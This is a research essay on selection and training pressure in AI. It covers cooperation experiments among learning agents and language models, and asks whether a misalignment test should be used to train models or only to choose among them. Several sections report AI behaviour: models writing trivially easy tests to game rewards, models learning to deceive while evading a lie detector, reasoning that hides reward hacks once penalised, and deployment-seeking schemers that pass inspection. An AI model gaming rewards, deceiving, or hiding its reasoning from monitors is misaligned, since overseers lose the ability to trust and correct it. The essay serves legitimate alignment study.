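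The closest experiment with language models has no selection among learners. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The first step earned a reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and the second earned one with ten times the weight for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which also gives the first step credit for the second reward, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. When each step was trained only on its own reward, the model earned less reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, with ten random seeds each.

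Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of steps over which they trained agents to maximise reward in a simple grid world. An agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing two boxes into a hole instead of one. An agent trained one step at a time didn't learn to do this, but agents became more likely to learn it as the training horizon grew.

Training on immediate reward thus hid the incentive to write easy tests, much as it hid the incentive to cooperate in the dilemma. Selection could reveal it again if a developer trained several such models and kept those with the highest total reward, because any model that happened to write easier tests would have an advantage. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this. There seems to be no replication of the 2020 experiments published in 2025 or 2026, and no version with a population of language models.

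A direct version would train several instances of a language model on immediate reward in the dilemma, with and without copying between them. The group without copying would be needed as a control, because a language model's training data contains a lot about the prisoner's dilemma and the model might cooperate from the start for reasons unrelated to selection.

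## Experiments: individual reward and group success among many agents

In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a learner that defected made its own next step harder. When many agents share an environment, though, a selfish action mostly harms the others. A gradient step on an agent's own reward does not account for that harm, and neither does selection among the members of one group. Selection can account for it only by acting on differences between groups.

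### A game in which keeping always pays more

In a social dilemma, each individual gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off if everyone takes it. In one public goods game, for example, four agents each have one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to every agent, including the contributor.

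| Contributors among the other three | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent always gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it. Yet each agent gets 2 if all four contribute and only 1 if all four keep their units.

Suppose half of a large population always contributes, and agents leave copies in proportion to their payoffs. The two-level Price equation then has terms of opposite sign. Contributors earn less than others in their group, but groups with more contributors earn more on average. The size of each term depends on who plays with whom:

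| Matching | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Change in share of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of four | +4.2 points | −12.5 points | −8.3 points |
| Contributors only with contributors | +16.7 points | 0 | +16.7 points |

The payoffs are the same in both rows. Random matching makes most groups similar, so the between-group covariance is small. Matching like with like makes all the variation fall between groups, so the contributors' groups contain no free riders. The between-group term reflects a real group effect because each contribution raises the payoffs of the other members.

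If the game multiplies contributions by $k$ and a fraction $r$ of the variance lies between groups, the change is:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z)}{\bar\pi}\,(kr - 1)$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a contributor and 0 for anyone else, and $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff. Contributing spreads when $r$ is greater than $1/k$. In this game $1/k$ is 0.5, while random groups of four give an $r$ of only about 0.25.

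### Evolving what agents find rewarding

In the clearest experiment with both levels, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 50 agents on two games played in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, and not at all once agents have stripped an area. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

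An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the sum of two rewards:

$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i(\mathbf{f}_i)$$

The external reward $r_i^E$ came from the game, mostly from apples. The internal reward $u_i$ came from a tiny neural network with inputs $\mathbf{f}_i$. In the more successful version, these inputs were the recent external rewards of all five players, so an agent could be rewarded when others collected apples. Gradient steps changed the agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, but not the reward network. The outer loop was a form of PBT that also made small random changes to the reward networks. Fitness scores counted only external reward, so a high internal reward did not by itself improve an agent's chance of being selected.

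| Matching | Internal reward | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Separate network for each agent | About 0 | Somewhat better |
| Like with like | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Like with like | Separate network for each agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One network shared by the group | Very high | Very high |

The results are total rewards for the group, and 400 is what a Harvest group earns if everyone takes apples as fast as possible.

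When agents were matched at random and had separate reward networks, an agent whose internal reward led it to clean would have fed four others that did not clean. With random groups of five drawn from a population of 50, only about 18% of the variance was between groups, so selection mostly favoured selfish reward networks.

Wang and colleagues ranked agents by recent cooperativeness, measured in Cleanup by time spent cleaning, and grouped those with similar ranks. This matching worked only when agents had internal rewards. Agents without them were still trained on apples alone, so gradient steps probably removed any habit of cleaning that selection had begun to spread. Training doesn't directly change a reward network, so selection can preserve one that rewards cooperation, which makes later training favour cleaning too.

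Grouping agents with similar levels of cooperativeness requires an honest measure of that trait, which may not be available. Shared reward networks avoid this requirement. In each episode, five different policies used the same reward network. Policies were selected on their own agent's reward, and reward networks on the group's total. Because all members of a group shared one reward network, there was no within-group selection term for those networks, much as fair meiosis leaves genes little chance to gain at the organism's expense. These groups did about as well as both the sorted groups and agents with a hand-designed aversion to inequality.

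*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler, common approach in which a designer gives each agent a fixed mixture of its own reward and the group's average. The evolved networks suggest that one mixture may not suit every game. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find others' rewards rewarding. The network for Harvest was more complex, perhaps because agents there also had to discourage one another from taking too many apples.

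The policies constantly switched reward networks, so the experiment had no lasting groups, and Wang and colleagues don't consider it a standard case of multilevel selection. Their agents also had perfect information about one another's rewards. The error bars show variation among agents in a population, not among repeated experiments, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the method would work again.

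### Teammates who win or lose together

Individual and group success are easier to reconcile when a whole team receives the same result. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams tried to take each other's flags on randomly generated maps, and the team with more captures after five minutes won.

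A win or loss comes after thousands of actions, and agents trained on that result alone learned nothing. Each agent therefore had an internal reward $\mathbf{w}$ that gave a value to events on the scoreboard, such as capturing a flag. The two loops had different objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\Big] \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

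Here $\rho_t$ denotes the game points at step $t$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the first quantity within each agent. PBT selected agents by the second and also adjusted their internal rewards.

The scores could still conflict. If an agent's internal reward overvalued tagging opponents, for instance, the agent could earn a lot of it while its team lost. Selection would tend to remove that internal reward, and the agent couldn't gain by outscoring its teammates because they shared the result. Agents also played with many different teammates, so their win rates partly reflected their individual contributions.

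On maps new to both sides, teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers won 25% of games against a fixed pair of agents, even after 12 hours of practice. Agents with hand-designed rewards stopped improving below the level of strong human players. The full agents also had a more elaborate network than these, so the outer loop doesn't explain the whole difference.

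Win rate inside the population can't measure this progress. Every game has a winning team and a losing team of the same size, so the average stays at 50% however skilled the agents become. If win rate is the trait in the Price equation, selecting better players gives a positive term, and the improvement of their opponents cancels it. Measuring the gain requires matches against outsiders, such as humans.

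### Language models that set problems for each other

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, trained language models with opposed rewards. Four "teachers" wrote coding problems and four "students" tried to solve them. Each was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model whose own 7 billion weights stayed fixed. A student made eight attempts at each problem and earned 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. If $\rho$ is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, a valid problem earned its teacher:

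$$R_{\text{teacher}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem solved once in eight attempts therefore gave the teacher the highest reward, 0.875, while an unsolvable problem gave none. Every ten training steps, the algorithm replaced the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student with altered or combined copies of better ones. The ratings came from contests between teachers and students, so training and selection both favoured teachers that set hard but solvable problems.

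The comparison was a single adapter that wrote problems for itself. It learned to set easy ones, and by step 100 some asked for nothing more than a function that multiplies a number by three. The population's problems grew more complex. After 200 steps, the average member of the population did better on outside tests:

| Test | Single adapter | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
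| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| MATH-500 | 59.4% | 69.8% |
| Average of seven maths tests | 34.1% | 38.2% |

The students' success rate on training problems rose and fell as the teachers improved, while the single adapter's success rate became nearly perfect. As in Capture the Flag, scores against current opponents measured ability poorly.

Selection among adapters may have contributed little. A version with only one teacher and one student, which left nothing to select from, still beat the single adapter on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from separating the two roles. The experiment is good evidence that conflict between individual rewards can help a group, but weak evidence about the outer loop.

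### When agents pass on only text

Most recent experiments on cooperation between language models leave the weights fixed. New agents inherit a prompt, a written strategy or a choice of model, so the transmission term reflects how a model rewrites or interprets the text it inherits, not gradient steps towards higher individual reward.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game with 12 agents. In each round, a donor gave up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors had information about recipients' earlier behavior, so agents could benefit from a reputation for generosity. The richer half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports that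 cooperation rose over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

The selection rule was the same for all three models, so the difference must come from how they played or how they wrote new strategies. The experiment can't separate the effect of selection from a bias in how the models write strategies, because a model might write more generous strategies each time, whichever agents survived.

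Pilgrim and colleagues measured this kind of bias with a control group. Their 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. One market fined wrong answers, and another charged for each token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control group, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose at random which agents' prompts to rewrite for the replacements.

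| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% |

The rise under random replacement was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts better at arithmetic. If so, selection reinforced that tendency in the market with fines and opposed it in the market with token charges. The control is a closer match for the market with token charges, because both replaced about two agents per round. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 per round, so it had fewer rewritten prompts.

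These agents competed but never affected one another's answers, so this wasn't a social dilemma. The market with token charges still reduced accuracy, which it did not price, because agents with short answers survived and short answers were usually less accurate. None of the agents knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so they couldn't have planned this change.

### Group size and population size

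In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 512 simulated users each chose one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer code. After each generation, users compared their payoffs with those of random others and were more likely to copy the choices of users who had earned more. A user who copied another adopted the same model and attitude but drew a new strategy of that type, so copying did not pass on an unusually good strategy.

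Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4 and 64 in three games: a public goods game with the same doubling rule as above, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that grows back. They ran each combination 100 times for 2,000 generations. In the table, 0% welfare is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
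|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains why results were better in small groups in the public goods and shared resource games. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of collective users and earn much more than other groups, which almost never happens in groups of 64.

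This is probably only part of the explanation, because group size also changes the incentive inside a group. A player who keeps their unit in the public goods game gains 0.5 more per round than by contributing it in a group of 4, but 0.97 more in a group of 64, where almost all of a contribution goes to others. Random groups of four also have too little between-group variance for unconditional contributors to spread in this game. But the agents' strategies could respond to others over 20 rounds, for instance by contributing only if others had, which may have made free riding less profitable.

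In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the population size and kept groups at six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total contribution falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys all remaining units with a known probability. Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five commercial models in mixed groups, then calculated which model would spread if agents imitated those with higher payoffs.

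Two of the models show the conflict between levels. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units per round, which is the fair share. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last. Five Gemini players and one such Qwen player would contribute only 118 units in total, short of the target. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, the Qwen player's expected payoff is 2.2 units and each Gemini player's is 2.0, whereas six fair contributors would each keep 20. The Qwen player can therefore expect more than the others in its group, but almost 18 units less than if it had also contributed its fair share in the last round.

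When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, the resulting populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations. The result for larger populations also depended on fairly strong selection and on which other models were available.

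Larger groups were worse for cooperation in one study, and a larger population was better in the other. Both results fit the same formula for the fraction of variance between random groups of size $n$ in a population of size $N$:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

| Study | Population | Group size | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Huynh and colleagues | 30 | 6 | 14% |
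| Willis and colleagues | 512 | 4 | 25% |
| Willis and colleagues | 512 | 64 | 1.4% |

With only one group, all selection is within it, and the lowest contributor always earns the most. A little variance between groups can change the outcome when missing the target makes everyone lose nearly everything.

Cooperation seems easier to sustain in pairs, where a player can retaliate against a partner who defects. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of 12, and a bias towards cooperation persisted under selection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations of the same game. Cooperation lasted, but its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected.

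*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026), appears to be the most direct comparison of individual and group selection. According to a summary by Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

Competition between groups can also change how much language models cooperate, even without selection. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents met the same opponents repeatedly, belonged to competing groups, or both. The model Qwen3 cooperated little under either condition alone and more under both together, mainly with members of its own group. An experiment on group selection therefore needs a control in which agents are told about the competition but its results don't determine which agents are copied.

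Training the weights on individual payoffs would add pressure against cooperation in all these populations, unless the reward also counted the group's success. This would be true even where selection favoured cooperation because similar agents were matched with each other.

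## Arguments and experiments: the same test used to train a model or to choose one

Suppose a developer has a fairly good test for an unwanted trait. The developer can add the test to the training reward, so that gradient steps improve the score, or use it only to choose among finished models. Either use would help if the test were perfect, but the two can give very different results when it is imperfect.

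### Keeping the test out of training

Some researchers argue that developers should use such a test only to choose among models, not to train them. In their argument, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the values they intend, and a random idea from the list works 10% of the time. On the test, 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. But a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

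A developer could train one model after another, discard the failures and keep the first that passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass, as would 90 of the 900 misaligned models. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and finding it takes 5.6 training runs on average.

The developer could instead train with a penalty for failing the test. Gradient descent can then reduce the penalty by turning a misaligned model into a nearby misaligned model that passes. Almost every model would pass, but perhaps only 10% would be aligned, as before. The 50% can be calculated from the assumptions, whereas the 10% is a guess about which models gradient descent would produce.

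If the trait value in the Price equation is 1 for aligned models and 0 for the rest, using the test to choose a model gives a selection term of +40 percentage points. Training on the test acts through the transmission term, and in this example it changes how many models pass but not how many are aligned.

Choosing models with a test quickly becomes less useful as fewer of the models are aligned and the test gets worse at telling them apart. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Two tests of the original quality would raise the chance from 10% to 90% if their errors were independent, but a misaligned model that passes one test may well pass the other.

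### When training on the test does better

Critics of this argument reply that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule has a place for both effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

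If a model passes the test, the odds that it is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones. Training on the test probably lowers this ratio, but it might raise the odds before the test by a larger factor. The figures for training below are invented.

| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among those that pass |
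|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, and the test becomes useless | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Training, and the test keeps some value | 40% | 2 | 57% |

If training raises the aligned share to 40%, it beats choosing alone whenever the likelihood ratio stays above 1.5. It can also require fewer runs, which matters a great deal when each run is expensive. If, in the last row, 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass, the developer needs 1.6 runs on average instead of 5.6.

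Which row is realistic may depend on when the training happens. Early on, acquiring the intended habit may be the easiest way for a weak model to pass the test, and the habit may then last. A capable model with settled habits might instead learn to recognise the test. Some tests could have a likelihood ratio below 1. For example, if a test penalises models for admitting mistakes, a mostly honest model could fail it more often than a deceptive one, and choosing by that test would then favour the deceptive model.

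Measuring the aligned share and the likelihood ratio for a real test requires another, more reliable way to tell which models are aligned.

### Training runs that share their flaws

The 50% figure also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, but real training runs use similar data and methods, and their designers learn from one another. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The first model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, but each failure is now evidence that later models are misaligned too.

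| Failures before the first pass | Chance of alignment, independent ideas | Chance of alignment, all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

If no idea works, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a misaligned model that passes. This strategy therefore produces an aligned model only 10% of the time, as in the pessimistic case of training on the test. Real lists of ideas presumably fall between the two columns. A developer should at least treat each failure as evidence against similar ideas, and stop trusting the test after a long run of failures.

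### How much pressure a choice can apply

Choosing among finished models is weaker pressure than training because it uses the score far less often. We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 20 checkpoints supplies at most:

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

This limit means that choosing one of 20 checkpoints can make a trait at most 20 times as likely. If one checkpoint in a million had an elaborate way of fooling the test, the chance that the chosen checkpoint had it would be at most 20 in a million. Gradient steps have no such limit, because they can build up the same trait a little at a time.

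In the Copilot project, choosing one of 14 candidates in A/B tests supplied at most 3.8 bits of information, while the 1.4 million pass-or-fail rewards used to train the shipped model could have supplied up to 1.4 million bits. Most of those rewards must have repeated the same information, so the real figure is much lower, but it is probably still far above 3.8 bits.

A small number of bits protects only against rare ways of passing the test. In the original argument, one in ten misaligned models passes without any pressure, so half the models that pass are misaligned.

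The protection also weakens when developers choose repeatedly. If each round starts from altered copies of the previous winner, as in population-based training, ten rounds of picking one in 20 can supply up to 43 bits, enough to find a combination of changes that would occur by chance once in ten trillion. In Eicher's simulation, repeatedly copying models according to test score brought scores close to the maximum without improving true value.

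Redesign has a similar effect. A developer who reads the test failures and then changes the training data or reward passes information from the test into the weights, even if the test never appears in the reward. After several rounds, the developer has in effect trained on the test by hand. The Copilot team built screening cases and a grader for the same flaw, which was a sensible way to fix it but made the screening cases weaker evidence about other kinds of flaws. A separate test that nobody consults during redesign would preserve some independent evidence.

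### One reward model, used for choosing and for training

Experiments on reward models have compared the two uses directly, although they choose among responses rather than whole models. The best known is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and its score was treated as the true one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models.

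Gao and colleagues then used each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generated $n$ responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's score as the reward. In both cases, the true score first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

They measured how far the responses moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. With $d$ as its square root, the true score $R$ followed these curves:

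$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies generally had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score fell later and more slowly.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With 20 responses this is 3.0 bits, less than the limit of 4.3 because only the very best responses become 20 times as likely. Even $n = 60{,}000$ gives only about 14 bits. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach the same true score, but Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare how much pressure different methods apply, since a model's responses can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

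At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning and choosing among candidates looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true score at first, but reached a higher true score at its peak. Choosing therefore doesn't seem safer in itself. Much of its protection comes from people usually choosing among only a few candidates, and that protection would disappear if they chose among enough candidates to raise the proxy score as high as training does.

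Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways for a proxy to fail, and two of them help to explain the shape of the curves. One is ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then a response with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected true score of:

$$\mathrm{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

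This has the same form as the breeder's equation. The true score rises by less than the proxy score, but it never falls. If it does fall, something else is responsible, most likely strong pressure producing responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Choosing among 20 ordinary checkpoints is probably affected much more by the smaller rise in the true score than by unfamiliar responses.

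Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

More recent work adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as choosing among candidates with normally distributed true scores, using $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$. They prove that the average gain in true score cannot exceed:

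$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm is natural, so $K$ is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. A choice among 20 candidates carries 4.3 bits, or 3.0 nats, so by the formula the gain is at most 2.4 standard deviations. With a perfect test, the best of 20 normally distributed candidates is 1.9 standard deviations above average.

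The second part of the formula gives the maximum pressure the data can support. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. Beyond it, more pressure on the proxy can't improve the true score and may lower it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The same pattern appeared under best-of-$n$ and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that gives extra weight to high-scoring responses. They didn't train any model on the proxy's reward, so the experiment can't reveal problems that arise only when weights change.

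### Evolution strategies: training made of choices

Evolution strategies fall between choosing and training. The algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy as a whole, and moves the original weights towards the copies that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their update is:

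$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Copy $n$ has weights $\theta_{\text{old}} + \sigma\varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. $Z_n$ is the copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Since the $Z_n$ average zero, the sum of $Z_n\varepsilon_n$ divided by $N$ is the covariance between score and noise. Each update is therefore a selection term from the Price equation, and repeating it many times amounts to training.

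Using populations of only 30 copies, evolution strategies raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings for each model and used the same settings throughout for evolution strategies.

They also report less reward hacking with evolution strategies. When they trained models to be concise, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They attribute this to evolution strategies improving the average score of a whole neighbourhood of models. If an exploit scores 10 points at one exact setting of the weights and nothing nearby, while an honest solution scores 6 throughout its neighbourhood, the honest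 solution has the higher average.

This explanation covers only fragile exploits. A habit such as flattering the grader might survive small changes to the weights, and evolution strategies would then reward it as much as any other training method would. Scoring whole models does not by itself protect against exploits when the algorithm does it repeatedly.

Later papers have mostly debated a different side effect, the loss of earlier abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with evolution strategies drifted several orders of magnitude further from the original than models trained with GRPO, and got worse at earlier tasks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites work that attributes this forgetting to large updates spread over many weights. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found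 that other abilities largely survived under suitable settings, and attributes the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. As with random mutations, most of this drift is probably perpendicular to the gradient, so it is a poor measure of how strongly a method has optimized the reward.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector becomes part of training. They used it to help label a language model's responses, then trained the model to prefer the responses with better labels. The model could become honest or keep deceiving in ways the detector missed.

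Both outcomes occurred with GRPO, where the model learns from its own new responses. Some models ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

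The difference fits the argument about variation. Training can reinforce evasion only if evasive responses appear, and a model that keeps writing new responses has many more chances to produce them. A fixed set of responses limits the behavior training can reinforce, much as a fixed set of checkpoints limits what a developer can choose. The results are also evidence against the view that training on a detector always fails. They don't settle whether training on the detector is better than holding it back, because the experiment compared only ways of training.

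### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

| Measure | Change during training |
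|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage of the report that contains these figures. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It's less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since ordinary reward can also increase hacking.

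The run also illustrates how training on a test can make the test misleading for choosing among checkpoints. A developer who picked the checkpoint whose reasoning mentioned hacking least would probably have picked a late one, and late checkpoints hacked more. The likelihood ratio in the odds formula would have fallen below 1, so selection would have reinforced the trait it was supposed to oppose.

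### Surviving both the reward and the decision to deploy

The arguments so far treat a model as simply aligned or misaligned. The behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, looks at the habits of thought inside an AI model. A habit influences what the AI does after release only if reinforcement learning strengthens or preserves it and the developers then deploy the AI. The behavioral selection model therefore predicts which habits will last from how the behaviour each one produces affects reward and deployment.

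Three kinds of motivation do well by this standard. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, builds on the same model and describes them:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, deployment or something closely tied to them for its own sake.
- Schemers want something that deployment would make possible, such as long-term power.
- Other systems have a patchwork of narrower habits that together earn high reward, such as writing code to suit faulty tests.

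All three can behave identically in training and so earn the same reward. The intended motivation may earn less than any of them if the reward is flawed.

The decision to deploy can distinguish between some of these motivations. A system that cares only about reward might misbehave whenever developers openly offer reward for it, even if that reveals the problem, while a system that cares about being deployed would give up the reward to avoid revealing itself. In an invented example, each training run ends with one dominant motivation. Training makes reward-seeking and deployment-seeking three times as likely relative to the intended motivation, and developers then inspect every model.

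| Motivation | Before training | After training | Chance of passing inspection | Share of deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 70% | 44% | 90% | 75% |
| Reward-seeking | 25% | 47% | 10% | 9% |
| Deployment-seeking | 5% | 9% | 90% | 16% |

Training favors reward-seeking, but the inspection selects against it, and the intended motivation rises from 44% to 75%. However, both training and the inspection favor deployment-seeking, the motivation that is hardest to detect, which rises from 9% to 16%. Redwood Research expects this to be a general risk of selecting against visible misalignment. Training directly on the inspection could be worse, because a reward-seeking system might learn to distrust the offer and pass the inspection too.

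Redwood Research thinks that developers could avoid this kind of overfitting fairly easily if they weren't racing one another. Under competition, they may have to choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

None of this is an experimental result, and real systems will probably fit the account only loosely. Training ends before it has removed all but the fittest habits. Many models probably finish it without ever trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded, and keep much of the character they got from imitating human text. What they learn may also depend on the order of events. For example, an early penalty for one hack may stop a model from ever trying a subtler version. Developers also shape motivations directly, by training on written descriptions of how a model should behave. One critic of this account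 considers that the most promising approach and thinks the account doesn't accommodate it well.

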